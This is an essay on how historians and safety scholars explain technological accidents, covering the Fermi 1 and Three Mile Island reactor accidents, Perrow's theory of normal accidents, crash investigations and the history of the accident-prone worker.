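# Technological accidents: how historians and safety scholars explain failures of complex systems, and what this means for machine learning

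## What counts as a technological accident

A technological accident is an unintended event in which a technical system, as built and used, causes serious harm or loss. Air crashes, reactor meltdowns, chemical releases and bridge collapses are familiar examples. Since the late 1970s, sociologists, engineers and historians have argued about why such accidents happen, and especially why they keep happening in industries that employ careful people and spend a lot on safety. They disagree partly about terms, most of which can be introduced through a fairly small accident from 1966.

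### The Fermi reactor

The Enrico Fermi plant, on Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit, had a breeder reactor, which makes plutonium fuel from uranium as it runs. Liquid sodium, rather than water, carried heat out of the core. Late in the design work, someone warned that if the core melted, the molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. The designers added a cone-shaped guide to spread the fuel out (Lochbaum 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). They covered its six faces with thin sheets of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point.

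Two of the sheets came loose, and the flowing sodium carried them up towards the core, where at least one lay across the coolant inlets. On 5 October 1966 the operators were slowly raising the reactor's power and had reached about 15 per cent when they noticed some fuel elements running hot. The control rods, which absorb neutrons to limit the reaction, were also further out of the core than they should have been at that power. At 3.09 p.m. radiation alarms went off and the operators shut the reactor down.

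Two bundles of fuel had partly melted, nearly 40 per cent of one and about 25 per cent of the other, according to Lochbaum's *Meltdown Proof* (2013). Lochbaum also reports later calculations and experiments indicating that the zirconium had blocked about 97 per cent of the coolant flow to the two bundles. No abnormal release to the environment occurred, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history, *Fermi, Unit 1*. The owners restarted the reactor three years and nine months later, without the missing sheets. By then, engineers had concluded that the total loss of coolant flow the sheets were meant to guard against could not happen.

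### Failure, accident, incident, near miss, hazard

A component fails when it does not do what its designers specified. At Fermi, the sheets failed when they broke away from their screws. A failure counts as an accident only if the damage spreads far enough. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) shaped much of the later debate, judged this by dividing a plant into four levels. *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a summary of his book for a university course, describes them. Parts, such as valves, make up units, such as steam generators. Units make up subsystems, such as cooling circuits, and subsystems make up the plant. Damage is an incident if it stops at a part or a unit, and an accident if it reaches a subsystem or the whole plant. American nuclear operators were filing roughly 3,000 event reports a year, and Perrow estimated that 90 per cent of them described incidents.

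By this test Fermi was an accident, since the core was damaged. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969), a letter in which the government's safety advisers approved the restart, uses a milder word, referring throughout to a "fuel melting incident". Perrow's scale measures damage to the machine, so an event can rank high on it without hurting anyone. No injuries were reported at Fermi, according to Michigan News Source.

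A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm and happened not to. Calling something a near miss requires a judgement about what might have followed had things gone a little differently, which nobody can observe. The journalist John Fuller called his 1975 book about the Fermi 1 meltdown *We Almost Lost Detroit*. The plant's owner responded with *We Did Not Almost Lose Detroit*, and Michigan Public's *50 years later, lessons learned from Fermi 1 meltdown* (2016) shows that the dispute continued half a century after the accident. Both sides agree that fuel melted and that the city was not harmed. They disagree about how much more fuel would have melted if the reactor had been at higher power or the operators had acted more slowly, and about what would then have escaped from the building.

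A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to an accident but has not yet done so. The Fermi reactor was in a hazardous state once a loose sheet was drifting beneath the core, although it could have stayed that way for some time without any fuel melting.

The zirconium sheet explains little of the accident by itself. According to the course summary, an advisory committee on reactor safety had insisted on it, the blueprints did not show it, the builders had not fixed it firmly enough to withstand the flow of sodium, and the operators had no established procedure for what they met on 5 October. Scholars use the term socio-technical system for machines together with the people and organizations that design, run and regulate them, and the rules and incentives involved. Most of these scholars now hold that the whole system fails in an accident, not just the machine.

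### Sabotage, natural disaster and ordinary use

Three other sources of harm lie close to accidents, and the borders are less firm than the definitions suggest.

Sabotage and misuse differ from accidents in that somebody means to do harm. ORNL 1407, an early reactor report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, lists fuel leaks, bomb damage, sabotage, floods and earthquakes together as reactor hazards, which is reasonable for estimating where the radioactive material would go. But the distinction matters a great deal for explaining why an explosion happened, because a saboteur's purpose explains it in a way that facts about the plant cannot.

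People can, however, act deliberately and cause harm they did not intend. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, deliberately fired on an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for an attacking aircraft, and shot it down. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) treats this as an accident and as evidence of how combat conditions affect a reliable organization. Someone who thinks the crew were wrong to fire before they were sure of the target could fairly reject the word "accident".

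Rule-breaking more often makes it hard to tell accidents from misuse. Staff who depart from written instructions are in one sense misusing the system, yet Dulac and colleagues cite studies in which operators, even in nuclear power plants, repeatedly modified their instructions, usually for sensible reasons to do with workload and time. If every departure counted as misuse, almost no failures would count as accidents. Misuse therefore usually means intending harm or using the technology for an illegitimate end, while shortcuts count as part of how the system normally runs.

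Natural disasters are hard to classify because people decide what to build where they might strike. Perrow left an earthquake that shatters a dam out of his analysis because the operators can do nothing to change the outcome. That reason is sound for a study of operators, but weaker for a study of the engineers who chose the site or the officials who approved it. The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan are the standard hard case. Power Magazine's *Japan Nuclear Watchdog*, a trade report from that year, begins with an earthquake and a tsunami that "ravaged" the plant, then covers the government's admission that fuel may have melted through the reactor vessels. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear (2016) instead stresses the Japanese parliament's 2012 conclusion that the root cause was collusion between the regulator, the industry and government officials. Both descriptions can be true. The tsunami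 would have come ashore anyway, but it could not have caused a meltdown if nobody had built a reactor there, or if the reactor had been adequately protected. On this view, Fukushima was a technological accident set off by a natural event, and many floods and fires would be classified the same way.

Perrow excluded what he called "run-of-the-mill pollution" because his subject was accidents, not normal operating releases. Nobody intends the illness that factory smoke causes, but the word "event" keeps it out of the definition, because the smoke comes from a plant that is working as its owners expect. Those expectations can change. Suppose a pipe leaks a little solvent, the managers decide that the repair can wait, and by the following year everyone allows for the leak in the monthly figures. The leak began as a small mishap and has become part of ordinary operation, though the same chemical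 has reached the same people throughout. There is a similar dispute about whether an algorithm has had an accident when it treats one group of people unfairly while running exactly as its developers built it. Accidents differ from routine emissions in the kind of explanation they need, since explaining a known and accepted harm is mainly a matter of finding who decided to accept it. The distinction does not depend on the amount of harm, and routine emissions may well do more harm in total than accidents do.

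### Reliability and safety

Dulac and colleagues argue that a system made of reliable parts is not necessarily safe, because reliability and safety are different properties. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, or an acceptably low risk of them, and it belongs to the system as a whole. An engineer can learn how reliable a valve is by testing it, but whether the valve is safe depends on what it connects to and what the rest of the plant is doing.

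Their main example is the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft lost in 1999. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals. The programmers had been told to treat such signals as a sign of touchdown, so the software switched off the engines while the lander was still in the air. The legs unfolded properly and the software met its specification, but the designers had not allowed for the effect of the legs' movement on the software.

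The Polar Lander's design did fail in the ordinary sense of the word. But if "failure" covers every shortcoming that an investigator can find afterwards, then every accident involves a failure by definition, and the claim that failures cause accidents doesn't help anyone find the causes. The narrow sense also matters in practice, because backup components protect against parts that break at random, but not against design flaws that every copy shares. A second copy of the Polar Lander's software would have shut the engines down at the same point.

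Unreliable things can also be harmless. At the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia in 1980, a janitor's shirt caught on the handle of a circuit breaker and cut the power to the control rod mechanism, and the reactor automatically shut down. The stoppage cost consumers several hundred thousand dollars, according to the course summary of Perrow, but the loss of power had put the reactor into a safer condition than before. Similarly, an operator who ignores a procedure because it would make matters worse is, strictly speaking, unreliable, but may prevent an accident. By contrast, the operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where part of the core melted in 1979, made matters worse by following their training and cutting back the emergency cooling water.

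Dulac and colleagues go further and argue that safety and reliability often conflict. Their example is an aircraft carrier, which would have fewer accidents if it slowed its landings, waited for perfect weather and used only its most experienced pilots, but would then be less able to train for combat. This conflict seems to be between safety and getting the job done, rather than between safety and reliability as they define it. The North Anna shutdown fits their claim better, because a reactor that stops at every doubtful signal is safer but supplies electricity less dependably.

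### Hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to judge that outcome more foreseeable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Anyone who writes about an accident is at risk of it, because the inquiry starts from the damage and works backwards. Signals that pointed towards the outcome stand out, while others that may have looked just as serious at the time are left out of the account.

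Before the accident at the Fermi reactor, the sodium leaving one of the fuel elements was hotter than the sodium leaving the others, by 20 to 25 per cent in June 1966 and by 40 to 47 per cent in August. Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, concludes that the staff "could have, and should have" recognized the trouble sooner, since a sodium-cooled reactor in California had a similar accident seven years earlier. The Department of Energy's *Sodium Reactor Experiment (SRE) Accident* reports that something also blocked the coolant channels in the California reactor, and that the metal cladding of 13 of its 43 fuel assemblies partly melted.

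But the staff at Fermi had not ignored the readings. They suspected either the fuel elements or the thermocouples, the sensors that measured the temperature, and moved four of the hot elements to other positions in the core to find out which. The test was sensible, but it could not distinguish a bad sensor from a blockage under the same position, since either would keep the reading high whichever element stood there. This is obvious to a reader who already knows about the zirconium, but the engineers who took the reactor apart afterwards needed much longer to find the cause. HyperPhysics' *Fermi I Breeder Reactor* dates their first sight of a loose piece, through a periscope, to August 1967, and in the meantime press reports had blamed a beer can. They removed that piece in March 1968. Costello's (1969) *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* records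 that in November they found a second, flatter piece, which was more likely to have caused the blockage. They could not say when it had torn free, so it was still unclear whether the sheet responsible was already loose in June, when the first warning came.

None of this clears the staff entirely. A reading nearly 50% higher than its neighbours', in a type of reactor that had already melted fuel once, was reason enough to keep the power low until someone found the cause, whatever it turned out to be. Lochbaum doesn't say how often the thermocouples at Fermi had misread, which would help in judging the decision. The case against the operators on duty on 5 October is weaker. Some analyses blamed them for not stopping the reactor sooner, but a faster shutdown might have done more damage by changing the temperature suddenly. Dulac and colleagues point to a related unfairness in how managers praise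 operators for breaking a rule when the result is good and punish them when it isn't, though the reasons may have been equally good in both cases.

### Five explanations

Scholars often agree on what happened in an accident but disagree about its cause, partly because they disagree about what ought to change. In the structural explanation, which began with Perrow, the cause is the structure of the system itself, because its parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and too quickly for anyone to step in. In organizational explanations, the cause is how companies and agencies set goals, handle pressure and read or misread warnings. Scholars who start from human error attribute accidents to ordinary mistakes that get past defences already weakened by designers' and managers' earlier decisions. Those who stress the limits of knowledge argue that engineers have to rely on beliefs that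 are reasonable but cannot all be true, and that some accidents happen simply because one of those beliefs was false. In the control explanation, which Leveson has developed furthest, an accident occurs when nothing in the socio-technical system enforces safe limits on its behaviour.

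## How historians study accidents

Accident investigators try to establish what happened and how to prevent it next time. Historians also ask how people came to call an event an accident, whom they held responsible, and why they accepted one explanation when others fitted the facts about as well. The engineers who took the Fermi reactor apart, for example, wanted to know what had blocked the coolant. A historian of the same accident would also want to know why newspapers had blamed a beer can, why the government's safety advisers preferred the word "incident", and why people were still arguing fifty years later about how close Detroit had come to disaster.

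Barbara Hahn, a historian of technology quoted in the American Historical Association's *Technological Change Isn't Linear* (2014), says that studying failures helps to identify what makes a technology work. Historians were slow to study accidents. Cooter and Luckin's *Accidents in History* (1997), a collection of ten essays, was meant to fill a gap in the study of how people in the past understood risk and danger. According to SafetyLit, its subjects include road accidents in wartime Britain and housewives as managers of home safety. In *Industrialization, Trauma, and Tragedy in the Nineteenth-Century Workplace* (2008), Luckin wrote that nobody had yet produced an overview of the accident in history.

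### Railways and factories

In 1830 the locomotive Rocket struck and killed the politician William Huskisson at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. Early accidents like this one led to the Railway Regulation Act of 1840. According to the trade magazine RAIL, the Act required companies to notify the Board of Trade, a government department, of every accident that caused injury.

Jones-Imhotep argues in *The Dangers of Systems* that, as the British railway network spread in the 1840s and 1850s, it became harder to believe that deaths like Huskisson's were freak events. By the 1860s people saw the railways as places where imperfect materials, flawed humans and failing machines routinely combined in ways that should have been impossible. In June 1865 a train derailed at Staplehurst in Kent, where a repair gang had taken up the rails on a low viaduct and the foreman had misread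 the timetable. The *Illustrated London News*, in an article listed by The Victorian Web, reported ten deaths. Within days, *The Times* published what Choi and Jones-Imhotep, in *Causality*, call an unsparing analysis. The idea that large systems routinely produce accidents is therefore more than a century older than Perrow's book. The Victorians still tried to prevent them, and within about fifty years of the 1840 Act the law required block signalling, which keeps trains apart on the same line; interlocking, which stops a signalman from setting signals and points in conflict; and continuous brakes on passenger trains.

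When registration of causes of death began in 1838, officials usually grouped accidents with other violent deaths. According to *The bones of the insane*, a study of fractures among asylum patients, they later began to classify such deaths by who was to blame, and in asylums they generally blamed the attendant.

Views of factory accidents changed in a similar way. Jamie Bronstein's *Caught in the Machinery* (2008), the book Luckin was reviewing, traces how the British went from treating workplace injuries as private tragedies early in the century to seeing them as a social problem that only government could solve. She dates the change to the 1880s. Workers helped bring it about. *Infrastructures of Injury*, a dissertation on sectors including railways and nursing, describes how injured people and their families relied on self-help until the 1870s, when strikes and union drives began.

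Newspaper reports are an unreliable guide to whether machinery accidents became more common over the same decades. Living with Machines, a British project that applied machine learning to digitized newspapers, maps and census returns, has plotted reported accidents by the victim's age and gender and by type of site. But the project's *How did machinery change accidents?* warns that the samples are tiny and give only an indication of general trends. Even a complete count could mislead, because the number of newspapers grew. *Working with Machines*, by Ahnert, Griffin and Lawrence, says Britain had 365 newspapers in 1851 and more than 2,000 by the late 1880s. If each paper had printed the same number of accident stories throughout, the total would have risen more than fivefold even with no increase in accidents.

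### Compensation and insurance

Until the end of the nineteenth century, an injured worker in England could win damages from an employer only by proving negligence. The Workmen's Compensation Acts of 1897 and 1906 removed that requirement and made employers pay for injuries "by accident", but neither Act defined "accident". Corfield (1913), a barrister who was also medically qualified, describes how judges interpreted the word in *What Is an Accident?*, a review for doctors.

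In 1868, a judge ruled in a shipping case that a snowstorm was not an accident because it was an ordinary operation of nature. Under the new Acts, the courts accepted frost and lightning as accidents. They also accepted the rupture of a man named Fenton, who felt something tear while working a machine, although he probably had a hidden weakness. The House of Lords accepted a wool sorter's anthrax over the protest of Lord Robertson, who foresaw that any infection caught at work would become an accident once a doctor had blamed a micro-organism. Most of the Lords also ruled it an accident when a man in poor health died of heat stroke on his second day in the stokehold of the liner *Majestic*, although the ventilation was good and others had worked there for years unharmed.

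Yet the Court of Appeal rejected a claim from a man who had fallen ill after breathing sewer gas for six hours. One judge asked whether the harm had happened at a particular time and place. Corfield could not see why six hours in a sewer was too indefinite when a longer period in a stokehold was not.

The Lords' decision about the stoker who died on the *Majestic* determined who paid for his death and whether it belonged in the accident figures. Comparing those figures before and after the Acts therefore partly measures the change in the law. Most employers passed the cost to insurance companies, which, according to Corfield, complained that the business was unprofitable. He thought the state might take it over. He also considered a medical examination for every employee, which would have identified people like Fenton in advance, but feared that it would put many of them out of work.

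### The accident-prone worker

Long before this, factory owners often blamed workers for accidents rather than look for flaws in the machinery, according to Nautilus' *The Tricks Used by Pilots, Surgeons, Engineers to Overcome Human Error*. Drink was a favourite explanation. *Drink and Accidents* (Holland, 1895) reports that the house surgeons at the Poplar Hospital for Accidents in London marked each casualty with a code for six months, and that all of them had expected to find more cases due to drink than they did. The codes had letters for home, work, street, drink, assault and teeth extracted, but none for a defective machine.

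After the First World War, psychologists formalized the suspicion that certain people had more accidents than others because of a lasting personal trait, and called them accident prone. Burnham's *Accident Prone* (2009) traces the idea from Germany and Britain to the United States, where it mainly flourished. It was used to keep such people, whom Burnham calls "misfits of the machine age", away from dangerous work. According to the publisher's summary of the book, insurance and psychology developed alongside the growing cost of accidents. The idea spread well beyond the factory. Times Higher Education's *Accident Prone* (2009) describes Pilot Officer Prune, a wartime cartoon character who regularly wrecked serviceable aircraft and whom the RAF urged its pilots not to copy.

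The evidence for accident proneness was easy to misread, because chance alone gives some people more accidents than others. Suppose a factory has 1,000 equally careful workers in equally dangerous jobs, and they average one accident each a year. If the accidents happen at random, about 368 workers will have none, 368 will have one, 184 will have two and 80 will have three or more. Those 80 are 8 per cent of the workforce and have about 26 per cent of the accidents, though they differ from their colleagues only in luck. To show that some workers are prone to accidents, a psychologist has to find that the same people have more accidents than average in later years too, and check that their jobs aren't more dangerous.

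In the later twentieth century, experts lost interest in the idea that some people are prone to accidents. According to Burnham, engineers and psychologists had turned to making devices safer for everybody, so it mattered less who used them. The cap on a medicine bottle, for example, protects toddlers without anyone having to identify the reckless ones. Burnham sees a "radical egalitarianism" in this, but does not think the engineers intended it.

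Jones-Imhotep (2026) argues in *The Broken Machine* that since the eighteenth century, people in Western democracies have used breakdowns to decide what a responsible person is like and who falls short. Victorian railway accidents, for instance, helped turn "systems" into a tool of self-governance. He traces the Gantt chart, a bar chart for planning work, to an early twentieth-century American effort to link the failure of machines with the idea of a failure as a kind of person. Although accident proneness is not one of his cases, it fits this pattern closely, because psychologists inferred a person's character from a record of damage. But employers and insurers also had financial reasons for wanting to know who would get hurt, and those reasons could have produced much the same theory without any larger concern about the self.

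### From the driver to the car

Road safety campaigns in the United States had long concentrated on careless drivers. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader blamed the manufacturers. He criticized the rear suspension of the Chevrolet Corvair, and he also described the second collision in any crash, when the people inside the car hit the steering column, dashboard or windscreen. Even if a driver's mistake caused the first collision, the car's design largely determined how badly the second one hurt people. The following year, Congress passed a law allowing the federal government to set safety standards for new cars.

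Nader changed which part of the accident people thought worth correcting. He had discovered no new facts about drivers, who went on making mistakes. His most famous example, the Corvair, was weaker than his general case. Government tests in 1972 found that the early Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars of its time. By then the standards were in force, and the argument for padded dashboards had never depended on the Corvair.

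Some public health researchers have since gone further and want to drop the word "accident" altogether. *Injuries are not accidents*, a 2014 paper, argues that the word suggests random events, when most injuries are predictable and preventable. That is a fair complaint about how people often use the word. But it had the opposite effect in the compensation cases, where the stoker's employer had to pay because the death was called an accident.

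### Galison on crash reports

Air crashes raise the same choice between blaming people and blaming machines, but the evidence is much better. Investigation boards are supposed to ask why a crash happened rather than who caused it, and as early as 1956 an American inquiry into a collision concluded that nobody was at fault, according to Longreads' *Why You've Never Been in a Plane Crash* (2024). In *An Accident of History*, Galison reads the reports of the US National Transportation Safety Board as works of history written with almost unlimited resources. He finds that investigators uncover many conditions without which the plane would not have crashed, including some that involve manufacturers, regulators and training, but also feel pressure to settle on one person, part or moment as the cause.

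Galison's most detailed example is United Airlines Flight 232. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of this DC-10 burst at 37,000 feet over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the crew without any normal means of control. They steered by varying the power of the other two engines and reached a runway at Sioux City, where the plane broke up. By his count, 185 of the 296 people aboard survived.

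Three months after the crash, a farmer found two pieces of the engine's titanium fan disk in his cornfields. The metal contained a cavity about the size of a full stop, left by a flaw that had formed when the alloy was melted in February 1971. This was the last batch the supplier made before General Electric, which built the engine, required a more thorough melting process. A crack had grown from the cavity over more than 15,000 flights. United's staff had inspected the disk six times with a fluorescent dye that reveals cracks. The last inspection was 760 flights before the crash, and the Board estimated that the crack was almost half an inch long by then. United's engineers argued that stresses in the metal might have closed the crack and kept the dye out. The Board replied that there was dye inside the crack, and blamed the inspection.

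The same report also contains evidence for a different conclusion. Valves could have saved some of the hydraulic fluid, and the designers could have set the pipes further apart. General Electric could have repeated its ultrasonic test after the final machining, which was probably when the cracking began. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, put the chance of losing all three hydraulic systems at around one in a billion and considered this too unlikely to require further precautions. The pilots' union pointed out that this estimate held only if the systems failed independently, and that debris from an engine could destroy all three at once. Jim Burnett, one of the lead investigators, dissented from the Board's conclusion. He considered the accident foreseeable and held General Electric, the aircraft's maker and the regulator equally responsible.

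Galison explains the narrower verdict partly by who gains from it. Companies want to limit their liability and don't want large parts of the industry implicated, while a regulator has an interest in finding that somebody broke a rule. The law also encourages a narrow verdict, because since 1938 investigators have had to name a "probable cause". Galison traces this phrase to the law on searches and warrants, where it means reasonable grounds for suspecting somebody of an offence.

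He also argues that any human cause can be redescribed as a technical one, and any technical cause as a human one. If an inspector misses a crack, the fault can be placed on a test that did not make the crack visible enough, and if a part is defective, it can be placed on whoever designed, made or approved the part. *Knowing When to Stop* (Vatz, 2016), a study of another air crash, quotes this passage. After an ATR-72 airliner crashed in icy weather at Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994, the American investigators blamed the aircraft's behaviour in ice and the French authorities' oversight of it. The French, whose industry had built the plane, blamed the crew for flying too long in freezing drizzle.

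Galison argues persuasively that evidence alone does not determine where a chain of causes should stop, but that does not make every stopping place equally good. A second inspector might have caught this crack, but better protection for the hydraulic pipes would help whenever an engine burst, whatever the reason. Burnett noted that the manufacturers made such changes readily after the crash, even to existing aircraft. A reasonable way to choose which cause to emphasize is to compare what a change would prevent with what it would cost, and by that test Burnett's dissent looks stronger than the majority's finding. Galison has no doubt that changes based on accident reports have saved lives.

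### Recorders and reconstructions

Investigators can argue at this level of detail only because machines record what happened. In *Forensic Media*, Siegel (2014) traces the history of such recording from an automatic recorder for trains, invented by the computing pioneer Charles Babbage, to flight recorders and car crash tests. He argues that these technologies turn disruptive chance events into reassuring stories of cause and effect, and that people value the technologies for the reassurance as well as the information.

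Galison also studied the crash of Air Florida Flight 90, which took off from Washington in heavy snow in January 1982 and hit a bridge. Investigators calculated from the pitch of the engine noise alone, recorded on the cockpit tape, that the engines had been turning at 80 to 84 per cent of their maximum speed, when about 90 was normal for take-off. But the pilots' main thrust gauge had shown full take-off power. Boeing's engineers got the same false reading on a similar aircraft when they taped over a pressure probe to imitate a blockage by ice.

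The words on the tape were harder to interpret. When the co-pilot checked the anti-ice system, most listeners heard the captain answer "off", but some heard "on". An FBI laboratory concluded that he said "off". During the take-off run the co-pilot said that something was not right, then that maybe it was, and then "I don't know". Airline trainers thought he was too timid to challenge his captain, but Robert Buck, a Boeing 747 pilot, heard two people trying to work out what was going on. Galison suggests that the co-pilot may really have been unsure.

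Reconstructions leave similar room for judgement. The Board blamed the Air Florida captain partly because pilots in a simulator could recover by applying full power soon after take-off, and it praised the crew of Flight 232 because simulator pilots could not land that plane reliably. The comparison is fairer to the crew of Flight 232, because pilots who enter a simulator knowing that the thrust is too low don't have to diagnose the problem, which the Air Florida pilots had about a minute to do. Siegel allows for such limits, and *When Things Go Wrong* (Nelson, 2014) quotes him as writing that the accident "thwarts even the most technologically advanced attempts to tame it".

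### Virilio and the shipwreck

The French philosopher Paul Virilio (1932–2018) wrote in *The Original Accident* (2005) that "to invent the sailing ship or steamer is to invent the shipwreck." Shahnaz Bashir, a media researcher, explains in a 2026 essay reposted on the newsletter kolaking that derailment arrives with the train and meltdown with the nuclear plant, even if the inventor cannot foresee them. Virilio also warned of an "integral accident", which happens everywhere at once because the same technology runs everywhere. In 2002 he staged an exhibition in Paris as a trial for a Museum of Accidents, where visitors would see many kinds of disasters side by side and stop treating each as a one-off. Morrow and Shields note in *Paul Virilio* (2019) that, unlike most historians, he used the past to diagnose the excesses of the present.

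The Fermi reactor supports Virilio's thesis, since its zirconium sheets caused an accident that could not have happened without them. The designers had fitted the sheets because they already expected accidents, but they did not foresee this one. The thesis would not have helped them foresee it, because it implies only that some new kind of failure will occur.

It is also nearly impossible to refute. The claim that trains brought derailment is true almost by definition, because there could be no derailments before there were rails. It would be equally true if one train in a hundred derailed or one in ten million, but passengers and regulators mostly want to know how often trains derail. Brakes and interlocking made Victorian railways safer, even though the characteristic kinds of accident stayed the same. The integral accident is a more useful idea because it identifies a condition that people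 can look for in advance, namely many users depending on one technology.

### Cases and rates

Historians can show that the official cause of an accident was one of several that could have been chosen, and who would have lost out if another had been. They can also show that a seemingly scientific category, such as the accident-prone worker, was shaped largely by the people who found it useful. This matters when comparing the five modern explanations, because the sociologists, engineers and safety consultants who proposed them also have interests.

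Most historians of accidents do not try to say how often accidents happen. Evans (1997), a safety researcher at General Motors, complained in *Accidents in History*, a review of Cooter and Luckin's collection, that the essays discussed the nature and definition of accidents but offered little structured information about past catastrophes. This criticism misses what the editors set out to do, but the limit is real. To calculate a rate, historians would have to count accidents by the same rules throughout and divide the total by a measure of exposure, such as hours worked or miles flown. The courts were changing the rules while Corfield wrote, and the number of newspapers grew too quickly for anyone to correct for its effect on the count.

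Some historians are assembling better counts. *Digital disasters*, a chapter on crowdsourcing, describes volunteers transcribing the Board of Trade's reports on accidents to railway workers in the early twentieth century to make a searchable database. To calculate accident rates from it, researchers will still need to find out how many people did each job and how many injuries went unreported. Detailed inquiries are also biased because they begin with a disaster. The report on Flight 232 shows that one inspection probably missed one crack. To learn how often inspectors missed cracks, a researcher would need to re-examine disks from engines that never burst, which crash investigators seldom have a reason to do.

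## System accidents and the claim that some are inevitable

Perrow developed his theory of accidents largely from a single case, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. He prepared a paper for the presidential commission that investigated it. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) argued that nobody could have prevented the accident and that others like it were bound to happen, "even in the best of plants". Whether he was right depends a good deal on what the operators could have known at the time.

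### Three Mile Island

The plant's second reactor had two separate water circuits. In the primary circuit, water under high pressure carried heat away from the core. That heat boiled the water in the secondary circuit, and the steam drove a turbine. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps in the secondary circuit stopped. According to the course summary of *Normal Accidents*, they probably stopped because about a cupful of water had leaked from a purification system and triggered a false signal.

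Emergency pumps started, but no water got through, because staff had closed two valves two days earlier and had not reopened them. A repair tag hung over one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed. The operators took eight minutes to notice.

Since the secondary circuit was no longer removing heat, the pressure in the primary circuit rose. A relief valve opened to bring it down, and the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. The core went on producing heat, as any reactor core does for days, because the fragments of split atoms were still decaying. The relief valve should have closed once the pressure had fallen, but it stuck open. These events took thirteen seconds. The same valve had failed before, and the owner had then fitted a light to the control panel. The light showed only whether the valve had been sent a signal to close, not whether it had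 closed, so the operators believed it was shut.

Over the next 140 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of water, a third of what the reactor held, escaped through the open valve. Pumps came on to force in cold replacement water, which could have kept the core covered, but the operators cut the flow back.

They did so because of the pressurizer, a tank in the primary circuit that normally holds half water and half steam. The steam absorbs shocks. If the tank fills with water, which engineers call "going solid", a sudden change of pressure can break a pipe, so the operators had learned in training to avoid this. The gauge correctly showed the water level in the pressurizer rising, and the operators interpreted the reading as they had learned to. But no gauge showed the level in the core, where the water was boiling. The steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer, so the tank was filling while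 the core ran dry.

Other evidence did not help much. So many alarms sounded that the operators had to switch some off, and the computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind. When hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded in the containment building, the pressure reached about half the design limit. An operator testified that they "kind of wrote it off" as a faulty instrument, which was a reasonable guess because several instruments were faulty.

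After about two hours, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong. According to the US National Academies, once the operators closed a second valve in line with the stuck one, the loss of water stopped and the level in the core slowly began to rise. More than half of the core had melted, although in 1981 Perrow still thought it had not melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported a total dose of about 3,300 person-rem to everyone living within 50 miles. Roughly two million people lived in that area, so the average dose was less than 0.002 rem per person. Six years after the accident, the clean-up was still going on and was expected to cost more than a billion dollars.

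### Complexity and coupling

Perrow defines a system accident, or normal accident, as one that comes from several failures interacting in a way nobody anticipated. In a component failure accident, which is much more common, parts fail in a sequence that designers did anticipate. He put the Fermi meltdown in this group and used Three Mile Island as his model of a system accident. In his 2001 encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, he counts four failures at Three Mile Island, three of which had happened before, and says the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

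Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned or unfamiliar ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Perrow (1999), in the updated edition of *Normal Accidents*, illustrates it with the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, a tanker that scraped a submerged wreck on the Mississippi. The gash happened to be next to the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The designers had not meant oil from the tanks to reach the engines, but the spaces were close together. Complexity also increases when one part serves several subsystems, when the system has feedback loops, when instruments take only indirect measurements, or when nobody fully understands the process.

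Perrow calls an interaction linear if it belongs to the normal sequence of production, or is at least easy to see. For example, if a crane's cable breaks above a boiler, the operator knows what will happen next. A system can be elaborate without being complex in Perrow's sense. He regards the manufacture of F-16 fighters as linear and universities as complex. Most interactions in any system are linear. According to the course summary, a system prone to system accidents might have 90 per cent linear interactions instead of 99.

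Tight coupling is the absence of slack. In a tightly coupled system the process cannot wait, the steps have to follow a fixed order, only one method will produce the result, and there are few spare supplies or people. Such a system has only the backups that its designers put there in advance, while people running a loosely coupled one can often improvise. Combining the two properties gives Perrow's grid:

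| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

A dam failure is easy to understand but hard to stop. Unexpected things often happen at a university, but a colleague can take an absent lecturer's class and the dean can reverse a bad decision. Little unexpected happens at a post office, and the staff have plenty of time to correct what does. Of these four, only the nuclear plant requires operators to deal with a problem they don't understand before it spreads.

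Perrow argues that the designers of a complex system cannot foresee every way in which failures might combine, so an unforeseen combination will eventually occur. If the system is also tightly coupled, the damage will spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Engineers can add safeguards, but these introduce more parts and more possible interactions. Managers cannot solve the problem either, because complexity requires operators to be free to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires them to obey a central plan immediately. Perrow concludes that some accidents in such systems cannot be prevented, though critics have disputed nearly every step of his argument.

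### Would anyone have foreseen it?

A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of parts (100 × 99 ÷ 2) and 161,700 possible groups of three (100 × 99 × 98 ÷ 6). Engineers might manage to check every pair for dangerous combinations of failures, but they could hardly check every group of three. Three Mile Island had between 1,000 and 2,000 valves, and even 1,000 valves form about 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless because the parts don't affect one another, so the number of combinations doesn't predict the number of accidents. But with so many to check, it is plausible that designers will miss a dangerous one.

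The note *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* objects on logical grounds that lasting states of a system, such as complexity and coupling, cannot produce an event, such as an accident, without another event to set it off. The objection corrects Perrow's wording more than his argument, since he already assumes that parts will fail.

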